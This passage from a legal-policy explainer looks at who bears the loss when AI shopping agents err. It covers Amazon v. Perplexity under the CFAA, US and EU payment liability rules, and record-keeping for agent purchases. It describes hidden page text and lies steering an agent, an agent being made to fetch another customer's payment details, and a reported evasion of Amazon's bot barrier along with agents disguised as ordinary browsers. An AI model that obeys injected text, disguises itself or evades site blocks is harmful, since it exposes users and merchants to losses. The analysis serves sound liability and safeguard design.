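Under article 8, a hotel that planted the lie would have trouble denying that it knew she didn't expect the result. It could still argue that she had expected to pay up to 150 euros a night, and that an extra 35 euros a night doesn't make the terms fundamentally different. Her case is stronger if hidden text made the agent pay more than the advertised price for the same room, because no buyer expects that.

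If a stranger planted the text, article 8 would normally let an innocent hotel rely on the booking, as apparent authority would. Maya first has to prove what her agent read, no matter who planted the text, and neither UETA nor the Model Law requires anyone to keep a copy of the page.

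## Does the user's permission entitle the agent to enter a website?

To book a room, Maya's agent has to use someone else's website, often through an account she opened there. Maya can give the agent her password, but the site's owner may not want software to use the site. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first case in which a US federal appeals court has ruled on AI agents under the main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. The government can prosecute, and a victim can sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

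### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. Comet runs on the user's own computer. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out what happens when a user asks the Assistant to find a product:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
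2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers reply with an instruction for the next step on the page.
4. The Assistant carries out that step in the browser.

Only the browser contacts Amazon. The appeals court found the clearest account of this in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

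Browsers usually send websites a user-agent string that names the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal an active agent. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the store. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon alleges Perplexity released, within 24 hours, a version of Comet that evaded the barrier. Amazon sued in November.

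### The March injunction required two permissions

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that the Assistant entered users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and that Amazon was therefore likely to win.

The order relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Power, a rival social network, had Facebook users' consent to use their accounts and kept using them after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored it on its servers. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied this rule to AI agents.

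Under that rule, a hotel could tell the supplier of Maya's agent to stay off its website, and her consent would not override the hotel's refusal. But the injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit put it on hold in March, according to Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### In August, the court held that the user had entered

On 4 August 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. They started with the word "access", which the Supreme Court had interpreted in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or a part of one. They then had to decide who had entered Amazon's computer system.

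The judges concluded that the user had entered Amazon's website "with the help of the Assistant". Perplexity's servers had not entered it, because they never communicated directly with Amazon's servers. Perplexity had not used the Assistant as its instrument to enter the site either. It received screenshots and sent instructions, and the judges held that this alone did not amount to entry. The Assistant couldn't be responsible, because the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the judges considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced it was.

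The court therefore didn't have to decide whether Amazon's permission was necessary. *Power Ventures* had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and mostly discussed authorization. Its requirement of two permissions is still law in the Ninth Circuit, but applies only if a court finds that the agent's supplier entered the site.

The judges also followed the rule that courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's conduct were a crime, its users might be guilty of helping to commit it. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed too, because that law also concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

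The hardest step to accept is that the tool was the user's alone, because Perplexity's servers worked out how to navigate the site and a tool can serve two people at once. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. At the June hearing, according to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested a different comparison, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. The court's answer is easier to defend if Perplexity is more like someone who tells a friend over the telephone which drawer to open, directing the search without entering the house.

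On 10 September, the court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the continuing case. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law. The August ruling assessed only Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far, so new evidence about which computers contacted Amazon's computers could still change the result.

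### An agent in the cloud while the user is away

Maya's agent may run on its supplier's servers, since it has to work while her laptop is closed. Those servers would contact the hotel's directly, whereas the fact that helped Perplexity most was that its Assistant reached Amazon through the user's computer. The court expressly left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity's control of the Assistant might amount to entering Amazon's servers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that agents carry more legal risk if they don't connect through the customer's computer.

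Many agents already run on their own virtual computers. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and concludes that where the software runs won't be a lasting test of who enters a site.

The judges also noted that the Assistant depends on the user's direction. Maya gave hers on Monday, and the agent acts on Wednesday. If she leaves a laptop running at home with the agent in its browser, her own computer contacts the hotel, as in Comet's case, but she is on a plane and can't stop anything. If she instead sits and watches an agent that runs in the cloud, she has far more control over each step, yet the supplier is more exposed to a hacking claim. She has given the same permission in both cases, so it seems odd for the result to depend on whose machine sends the request.

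### The case for presuming that the agent is authorized

Wu proposes that courts presume a supplier shares the user's authorization when its agent carries out the user's task. A website could overcome the presumption by showing that a particular entry served the supplier's own purposes. The supplier would be covered if the agent logged in to Maya's account to book a room, but not if the supplier used the same login to copy hotel prices for a product of its own.

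Part of the argument comes from agency law. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued since 2016 that a person who uses someone else's password is authorized only while acting as the account holder's agent. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) applies this to Perplexity and compares the password to a house key that an owner lends to an employee to feed the pets. The permission covers going in to feed them, but presumably not going in to read the owner's letters. However, the comparison assumes that the person lending the key owns the house, while Maya only has an account on the hotel's computers.

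Wu treats a website owner's ban on agents as a limit on how people enter. In *Van Buren*, a police sergeant searched a licence plate database for money, against his department's policy. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and the policy restricted only his purpose. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a company used automated tools to download support files on behalf of Oracle's customers. Oracle's terms prohibited the method, but the customers were entitled to the files, and the Ninth Circuit found no violation of California's computer crime law. Maya is similarly entitled to use her account, and the owner objects only to her choice of software.

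Wu also argues from fair warning. Without a presumption, the same purchase could be lawful or a federal crime depending on which machine the agent runs on and whether the site has objected to the agent, neither of which a user can easily see.

The presumption has a practical weakness, because the website's operator never sees the user's instruction and can't readily tell whose task the agent is doing. Wu replies that operators can examine the requests that reach their servers and obtain the rest of the evidence in a lawsuit. A lawsuit is too slow for a hotel deciding whether to serve a page. A signed mandate could immediately show the hotel that Maya had given this agent a task. But AP2's mandates authorize purchases, so logging in and reading account pages would need a new format.

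Under Kerr's test, a thief's agent is not authorized even if it has Maya's password, because it isn't acting for her. If Maya cancels a task, the test also seems to end her own agent's authorization, even though her password still works. Wu's rule fits a hijacked agent less well. If a stranger's hidden text makes her agent search her account, the agent is serving neither her nor its supplier, and Wu's exception covers only the supplier's own purposes.

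### Why platforms want a say of their own

In its request for a rehearing, Amazon argued more broadly that website owners are entitled to guard against the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of agents and are best placed to do so, according to MLex (2026). In an earlier letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security.

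The appeals court found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing on the evidence before it. Such concerns deserve more weight in general, because experiments have shown that text on a web page can make an agent fetch another customer's payment details. A user's consent covers only her own data and money, so she can't accept that risk for the site's other customers.

Amazon's commercial objections are weaker. It told the court that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price for a customer, but the judges found this evidence of harm weak and abstract. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. Perplexity says users want to avoid "the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards" them with (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). A shopper who prefers software that skips the advertising is choosing how she shops, and Amazon's loss of influence over her shopping is a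 poor reason to call the software's maker a hacker.

Amazon has also used an agent to buy from other companies' websites. Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon. Around Christmas, she noticed orders from gibberish email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Amazon had copied her product listings and was buying from her on behalf of its customers, some of whom then complained. This makes Amazon's position look inconsistent, but Burzio's experience shows why a seller may reasonably want to know when software is buying.

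### Agents disguised as ordinary browsers

Wu argues that disguising an agent doesn't turn a permitted entry into hacking, because the user's password is still valid and the site has blocked only her tool. That reading of the CFAA is persuasive, but a disguise also makes the evidence about a purchase less reliable. If Maya's agent books a room while posing as an ordinary browser, the hotel's log shows her account, a page containing the word "nonrefundable" and a click, which looks like proof that she saw the term. If the hotel knew it was dealing with software, it could ask for a mandate or send Maya the terms for approval.

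Agents should therefore identify themselves, even if no hacking law requires it. But a site that can recognise agents can also block them all. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that Amazon complained, among other things, that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse uses passwords from secure storage and can't see them. If sites block agents that identify themselves while disguised ones get through, suppliers have a good reason to keep disguising their agents.

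### What the site's terms may still forbid

People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorized agent's access "violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service, but it didn't decide which restrictions would be enforceable or whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws.

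A website can win a claim based on its terms even when a hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not unauthorized access. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

Those terms can also put the user at risk, because if Maya is the one who enters the site, she may be the one who breaks its rules. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He worries about people facing legal risk because they didn't check each site's rules, but also asks why the law shouldn't support an owner who has clearly refused entry. Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers who use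 forbidden agents, though Wu finds no sign in the case record that it has closed any over the Assistant.

The case is about entry, so it provides almost no evidence of what a user wanted to buy. If the Assistant had ordered the wrong kettle, the user would still have been the one who accessed Amazon. Maya's login shows at most that she let the agent into her account.

The court also did not decide whether a purchase is valid when the website's terms forbid the agent that made it. A hotel whose terms ban agents could accept Maya's booking without complaint, then invoke the ban if prices rise and it wants the room back. Courts would have good reason not to allow this if the hotel knew that software had made the booking. But if the agent had posed as Maya, the hotel could argue that it never had the chance to object.

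## Who bears the loss when a payment was authenticated but not wanted?

Payment law can give a different answer from contract law. Casa Verde might be entitled to hold Maya to the booking while her bank has to refund the 280 euros, or the booking might fail while the bank rightly refuses a refund. When Maya complains on Friday, her bank has to decide whether she authorized the payment, under rules written with a human payer in mind. Wagman sums up the difficulty: "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge."

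The rules depend on the country and the type of payment. For American consumers, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a bank account, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both, with official comments on how they apply. Suppose first that Maya has an American bank.

### Debit cards: the friend who overspends

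Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the "access device", meaning a card, a code or another means of reaching the account. If Maya lends her brother her debit card to buy lunch and he buys a television, she is "fully liable", according to the official comment, unless she had already told the bank that he could no longer use it.

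*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, applies this exception to software. Under this reading, a consumer who gives an agent her credentials is presumed to have authorized its payments, even those outside the scope she intended. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which excludes software. That probably doesn't spare Maya the loss. If the agent is her tool, she initiated the payment. If the company that runs the agent initiated it, she gave that company the means of access. If no person initiated it, the payment doesn't meet the definition of an unauthorized transfer.

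Maya may have a better argument under AP2, because the credential provider keeps her card details and her agent never holds them. She could say that she gave the agent's supplier permission to spend up to 300 euros, that this permission isn't an access device, and that the supplier had no actual authority to start a 400-euro payment. Her bank would reply that the mandate and the agent's key together are a "means of access". The regulation's wording is compatible with both positions.

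Lande (2026), a lawyer who advises banks, expects the opposite problem. Lande warns in *New Reg E Liability* that shopping agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E, and points out that the errors a bank must resolve include incorrect transfers. But if the agent asked the bank to send 280 euros to Casa Verde and the bank did so, it is hard to see what the bank got wrong, so Goodwin's reading fits the text better.

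Maya has the advantage on proof. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, as set out in GovInfo's *§ 1693g. Consumer liability*, the bank has to show that she authorized the transfer. If it can't, eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits her loss to $50, provided she reports a stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the theft. If she takes longer, her maximum loss is

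min(500, min(50, a) + b),

where a is what the thief took in those two days and b is what the thief took afterwards, counting only transfers that a prompt report would have prevented. If a is $280 and b is $290, she can lose $340. She also has 60 days from when the bank sends a statement to report an unauthorized transfer on it, and there is no cap on later losses that her silence made possible. The bank must extend these deadlines for good reasons, and the act mentions long trips as an example, which would help someone who was offline.

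### Credit cards: apparent authority again

For credit cards, the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* define unauthorized use as use by a person who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. Apparent authority comes from state law, so the bank can rely on the appearance of permission, even if Maya had given none. Under the official comment on overspending, which is almost the same as the one for debit cards, a cardholder who lends a card is liable for the borrower's use of it until she tells the issuer to stop accepting that person's purchases.

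Paying the bills can also create apparent authority. In *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co.* (FindLaw), an employee had run up personal charges on a company's account. The appeals court held in 2004 that by paying those charges month after month without objecting, the company had led American Express to believe the employee had authority to make them. If Maya's agent has shopped for her for a year and she has paid every bill, her bank can make a similar argument about the next purchase.

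Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, protects Maya better against fraud than Regulation E does. Regulation E's comment covers a thief who obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. Regulation Z's comment also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud", without having the card. An attacker who uses hidden text to make Maya's agent pay never has her card, so Regulation Z's wording fits that attack much better. A court would still have to decide whether the attacker or the agent initiated the payment.

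A credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use is at most $50. It is zero if a thief orders online with only the details printed on the card, because the issuer has then provided no way to identify the user. A mandate signed with a fingerprint might count as a way to identify her, so a stronger signature could raise her liability from zero to as much as $50. As with debit cards, the issuer must prove that she authorized the purchase (Truth in Lending Act, GovInfo).

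If Maya cancels her trip on Tuesday and tells only her agent to stop, her position with the bank doesn't change. If she notifies the bank, the exception for people she trusted with her card ends under both regulations, so a payment on Wednesday could be unauthorized. She would have to describe the software clearly enough for the bank to recognize it, perhaps by sending the agent's public key from her mandate.

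### Does "my agent misread me" fit a card dispute?

An American cardholder can also dispute a charge as a "billing error", which covers more than lack of authority. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, the grounds include a purchase that the cardholder or her "designee" did not accept, and one that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Examples in the comments include the wrong quantity, late delivery and goods that differ from the agreement. Maya must send written notice within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. She can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, and the issuer may not report her as late for doing so.

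Goodwin thinks these grounds leave more room to dispute an agent's purchase than Regulation E does. That seems right when a hotel provides a different room from the one it sold. The grounds don't help Maya much with the nightclub, because Casa Verde provided exactly the room her agent agreed to. If the agent is her designee, its acceptance may count too. The rule also excludes complaints about the quality of something the consumer has accepted, so her case gets weaker if she sleeps there.

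Maya can, however, use the same procedure to ask for evidence. A consumer can send a billing error notice to request clarification of a charge, including documents, but not to request receipts alone. She could ask what the charge was for, who accepted the cancellation terms and what evidence the issuer has of her approval.

The issuer has two billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. After that it can't take back a credit it gave the cardholder, even if later evidence shows she was wrong. Under AP2, the issuer may have only the hash of the hotel's signed offer, and if a copy of the offer arrives on day 100, it is too late to reverse the credit.

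When investigating a claim, the issuer may compare the purchase with the cardholder's past spending, check where the goods went, and ask what she knows about the person who used the card. It cannot reject her claim solely because she refuses to file a police report. Most of these steps are designed to detect a stranger using the card. An agent that buys ordinary things for delivery to her own address would pass them even if it had misunderstood her instructions.

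A separate rule, in GovInfo's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2012), lets a cardholder raise a complaint about the seller against the card's issuer. This rule fits the lie about the 110-euro room better than any billing error because it covers the hotel's misconduct. But the cardholder must first try to resolve the complaint with the seller, and the purchase must normally exceed $50 and take place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. A booking at a Lisbon hotel does not meet the location requirement unless state law treats an online booking as made where she lives.

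Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard run their own dispute systems alongside these laws. The bank that issued the card sends the complaint to the merchant's bank. The merchant can accept the loss or reply with evidence. If the two banks can't agree, the network decides. The usual grounds are fraud, processing errors, goods that never arrived or didn't match their description, and missing refunds. If Casa Verde advertised quiet rooms on its page, Maya could claim that her room didn't match the description, and she wouldn't have to prove what she told her agent. If the page didn't mention noise, none of the usual grounds applies.

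If the cardholder passed an extra authentication check called 3-D Secure, for example by approving the purchase in a banking app, the loss from a fraud dispute usually moves from the merchant to the card's issuer. The check can show that Maya approved a payment, but not whether she wanted that room. She also can't complete the check on Wednesday while she is offline.

Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026) says American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against an AI's incorrect purchases. If that is right, Visa and Mastercard customers have to use an existing ground for dispute. The article also suggests giving the agent a separate account with a small balance, which limits the loss even without a successful dispute.

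### Business transfers and the security procedure

A company that lets an agent send bank transfers has much less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every American state has enacted, governs wire transfers and similar payments between businesses. It doesn't apply to transfers covered by the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, such as Maya's debit card payment, but it would apply if her employer's software wired 280 dollars to a hotel.

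Under section 4A-202, an order binds the customer if the customer authorized it or agency law makes the customer responsible for it. If the bank and the customer have agreed on a security procedure, an order that passes it can also bind the customer "whether or not authorized". Three conditions must hold:

- The procedure is a commercially reasonable way to guard against unauthorized orders.
- The bank accepted the order in good faith.
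- The bank followed the procedure and any written instruction from the customer about which orders to accept.

A judge decides whether the bank's security procedure was reasonable, considering the customer's wishes and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks use. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves took more than $588,000 from a builder's account. The bank's system had flagged the payments as very unusual, but nobody reviewed them, and the appeals court found the procedure unreasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a company had turned down a system that required two people to approve each transfer. The company bore the loss when a thief sent $440,000 to Cyprus.

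Under *Choice Escrow*, a company may have agreed to carry the risk if its bank offered a second human approval as a safeguard and the company switched it off so that its unattended agent could pay suppliers overnight.

Under section 4A-203, the customer can also recover the money if it proves that the order came neither from someone it had trusted with payments nor from someone who got in through its own systems or another source it controlled. It doesn't matter whether the customer was careless. A thief who copied the agent's key from the customer's server got in through its systems, so the customer would normally bear that loss.

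Written instructions to the bank are the company's best protection. If the company tells the bank in writing to accept hotel payments only up to 300 dollars and only to three named hotels, the bank can't ignore those limits and still rely on the security procedure. The instruction has to reach the bank in time and mustn't conflict with their contract. Limits stored only in the agent's settings don't give the company this protection.

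### Consent under EU law

Under article 64 of the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form she and her bank agreed. The directive has no general exception for payments made by someone to whom she gave her card. If Maya's agreed form of consent is a mandate with a 300-euro ceiling, a 400-euro payment exceeds it and is arguably unauthorized. Under American rules, she would probably bear the loss.

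Her argument is weaker if the agent logs in with her password and passes the bank's checks, because the bank never saw a ceiling on the payment. The bank could also argue that handing over the password was grossly negligent, which would remove the limit on her liability.

If a customer denies authorizing a payment, article 72 requires her bank to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical fault. The bank's record that someone used her card or app is "in itself not necessarily" sufficient to prove that she authorized the payment, or that she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. The bank needs supporting evidence to accuse her of fraud or gross negligence. A signed mandate is better evidence than a log entry, but doubts remain about who used the key and what the screen showed.

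The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer can lose up to 50 euros if someone stole her card or credentials, and more only if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. She must report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at most.

PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The payer must supply at least two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. For a remote payment, the approval must be tied to a specific amount and payee, but Maya doesn't have an amount or a payee on Monday.

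One way round this is for the merchant to start the payment under an earlier agreement, as subscription services do. The customer then authenticates only once, when she sets up the agreement. Whether a payment started by her own agent can count as merchant-initiated is doubtful, since the merchant didn't decide to buy. If her bank should have required strong authentication and didn't, she bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless she acted fraudulently, but the missing check doesn't by itself make the payment unauthorized.

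Article 76 comes closest to protecting what a payer expected. It covers authorized payments that a merchant initiates or that go through the merchant. The payer has eight weeks to ask for her money back if her authorization didn't state the exact amount and the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending, her contract and the circumstances. The test covers only the price, so it might help with a 400-euro charge but not with the nightclub, because she expected to pay up to 300 euros and the hotel charged 280.

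### What is changing in Europe, Britain and the United States

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a directly applicable Payment Services Regulation. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted both texts on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. On 2 November, the European Parliament's website still listed the Council's position as awaited. The new rules therefore don't apply to Maya's booking yet.

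The EU's Payment Services Regulation will take effect in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, which describes the April texts, gives 21 months after entry into force for most rules and 27 for those on checking a payee's name. Even the shorter period runs to the end of April 2028 or later.

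The regulation strengthens banks' duty to monitor payments and links refunds to monitoring failures, according to Arthur Cox. That could help after a theft, but even close monitoring would be unlikely to flag a 280-euro hotel payment made by a traveller's own agent. The EU's AI Act doesn't solve this problem either. According to Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling card disputes, the Act doesn't list shopping agents as a high-risk use.

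The UK still uses its own version of PSD2's rules. The law requires explicit consent to start a payment, and existing rules on standing permissions only partly cover an agent that acts in many settings. Payment Expert (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) listed payments by agents as an open policy question in a formal list of priorities for the first time.

In July, the government opened a wider review with HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). It had already committed to start revoking the detailed rules on strong authentication so that the FCA could write more flexible ones. Lewis Silkin's *HM Treasury consults on a future proof framework for payments* (2026) notes that the consultation asks whether the ideas of consent, authentication and liability for unauthorized payments still work for agents. Responses were due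 by 6 October, according to Linklaters' *UK to future proof payment services*.

Malcolm Dowden, an AI lawyer at Pinsent Masons, sees the core issue as agents making payments that exceed the payer's authority, either because the model hallucinated or because it pursued its goal too far. A new authentication rule won't settle that, because an agent can present valid credentials even when it exceeds that authority.

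American regulators have done less about payments. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned that businesses can't abdicate responsibility when their agents go wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). That warning helps Maya if a hotel's agent misleads her, but it leaves open who pays when her own agent makes the mistake. In Congress, Representative Bill Foster asked whether the law offers enough certainty when an agent's payment goes wrong, according to Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

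### The five Lisbon failures

The table shows whether Maya or her bank would probably bear the loss. It assumes she hasn't used the room and leaves out any later claim against the hotel or the agent's supplier. "Settled" means the rule's text or an official comment covers the point, and "inferred" means the answer extends the rule to a new situation.

| Failure | US debit card | US credit card | EU, under PSD2 |
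|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses Maya's key | The bank, except $50 if she reports promptly; settled for cards and codes, inferred for a signing key | The bank, except at most $50; settled for cards, inferred for a signing key | The bank, except up to 50 euros, unless she was grossly negligent; settled for cards, inferred for a signing key |
| The agent spends 400 euros | Maya, unless she had told the bank to stop; settled for a human helper, inferred for software | Maya, on the same terms; settled for a human helper, inferred for software | The bank, if the 300-euro ceiling was part of her consent; inferred |
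| The room is above a nightclub | Maya; inferred | Maya, unless the hotel had promised quiet; inferred | Maya; inferred |
| A lie steers the agent to the 145-euro room | Maya; inferred | Unclear, because the comment on fraud may cover it; inferred | Maya, because the payment was within her limits; inferred |
| Maya falsely denies the purchase | Maya, if the bank proves authorization; burden settled, weight of a mandate inferred | Maya, if the issuer proves authorization; burden settled, weight of a mandate inferred | Maya, if the bank proves consent; burden settled, weight of a mandate inferred |

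The two systems differ most clearly on the 400-euro payment. Under American rules, liability depends on whom Maya trusted with her card, so a limit she set privately has little effect. Liability under PSD2 depends on what she consented to, so the same limit can decide the case if it was part of the consent she agreed with her bank.

The burden of proof matters most when the bank has a valid signature but can't tell whether a thief made the payment or the customer is lying. If the signature isn't enough to persuade a court, the bank has to refund honest victims and dishonest customers alike. Banks therefore have a strong reason to want records that connect the signature to the person, such as mandates that start from a credential the bank issued.

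### What the banks say

At the November 2026 annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, a panel discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated. PYMNTS reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds to dispute an AI agent's purchase, and that a shopping task could give the agent more access to a bank account than the purchase requires. An enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

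Banks elsewhere have mostly stressed that it is uncertain who bears the loss. In an interview quoted in TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*, Mike Lozanoff, head of merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether an agent could hallucinate and buy something nobody had asked for. He said it wasn't clear who would have to fix the mistake. A group of global banks published principles for agents' purchases in September along with a warning about safety, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

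The Consumer Bankers Association adds that agents may start paying through new systems that protect consumers less than cards do, but its paper does not call for immediate new regulation. At a panel covered in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, one speaker expected consumer agents to need limits set by the bank, as corporate payment software already has. The bank could at least enforce those limits.

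There are good arguments for the New York attorney's proposal. The supplier controls the agent, while Maya and her bank do not, and it can spread the cost of mistakes over all its customers. But the payment rules above mainly divide losses among customers, banks and merchants. Maya's claim against the supplier depends largely on its terms of service, and Goodwin believes the real risk lies in disputes between users and these platforms.

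A rule that made suppliers pay would also need a way to tell a misread instruction from a change of mind. In the case of the room above the nightclub, the payment records don't show whether Maya asked for quiet on Monday or only thought of it after a bad night's sleep.

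## What records show afterwards what the person asked for?

A shopper tells an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, and the shopper disputes the charge. The retailer has an order from the shopper's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, uses this example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the instruction.

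The shopper may have approved the agent's access to the store weeks earlier, so the purchase can go through. The agent presents a valid token that permits checkout, and the retailer never receives the words "do not buy it".

### Luitel's five conditions

Luitel wants evidence that covers all three companies, and lists five conditions for it:

- A verifiable record ties together the user's account, the task and the agent that was working on it at the time.
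- The limits are specific to that task.
- Investigators can verify the links between the companies' records.
- Someone checks the limits before each action.
- Anyone can detect later changes to the records.

In Luitel's design, the provider keeps the original request, turns it into limits that other companies can enforce, and shows those limits to the user for approval. It then signs a record of the account, the agent and the task. Every request carries a random task reference, which each company stores so that an investigator can collect the records of one task. The reference itself gives the agent no authority. At checkout, the retailer compares the purchase with the signed limits and refuses it if those limits rule out buying.

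AP2's mandates and receipts already provide much of this record, but that record begins with the limits. Luitel's design also keeps the person's original words, so an investigator could see that Maya asked for a "quiet" room and that "quiet" never became a limit.

AP2 handles the shirt problem more simply. A shopper who only wants a search has no reason to sign an open mandate, so the agent has nothing to present at checkout. This helps only if the retailer requires a mandate, because a retailer that still accepts an old token will sell the shirt without one.

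### Who holds the records of Maya's booking

| Record | Who holds it | Who could alter it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's original words | The agent's provider, and perhaps Maya | Whoever has the only copy | What she asked for, including "quiet" |
| Limits she approved | The agent; the credential provider and the hotel hold parts | Only someone with the signing key | What she permitted |
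| The agent's tool calls | The provider | The provider | What the agent searched for, opened and booked |
| Pages the agent read | The provider, if it saved them | The provider; the hotel can change its own copy | What the agent learned about the rooms |
| Receipts | The hotel, the processor and the agent | Only the signer, and other copies would expose a change | That the hotel and the processor accepted the mandates |
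| Notifications | The sender and Maya's email service | Either of them | What someone sent her and when |
| Later conduct | Maya, the hotel and her bank | Maya chooses how she acts | Whether she treated the booking as hers |

The signed limits are the hardest of these records to alter, but Maya's original words are much better evidence of what she wanted. Those words are easy to lose. If she spoke to her agent, the provider may have kept only a transcript, and the speech-to-text software could have transcribed "quiet" as "quite".

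Tool calls can show where a booking went wrong. If the agent searched for "quiet hotel Lisbon" and opened the noise complaints before booking, it still had the request for quiet but failed to act on it. If "quiet" is missing from every search, the agent probably lost that request on Monday.

A log is less useful when the agent uses Maya's own login. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online identity, compares this to giving another person your password. The agent's actions look the same as hers in every log, so an investigator can't tell which of them acted. Maya could blame the agent for a booking she made herself, and the record of a booking the agent made would point to her.

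Retailers have their own reason to keep evidence, because some customers may blame an agent for a purchase they simply regret. Pinsent Masons advises retailers to ask their payment providers now what proof of authorization to keep for card disputes.

### How a log can reveal changes

A tamper-evident log links each entry to the one before it. For each new entry rₙ, the software hashes the previous hash and the entry together:

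hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ).

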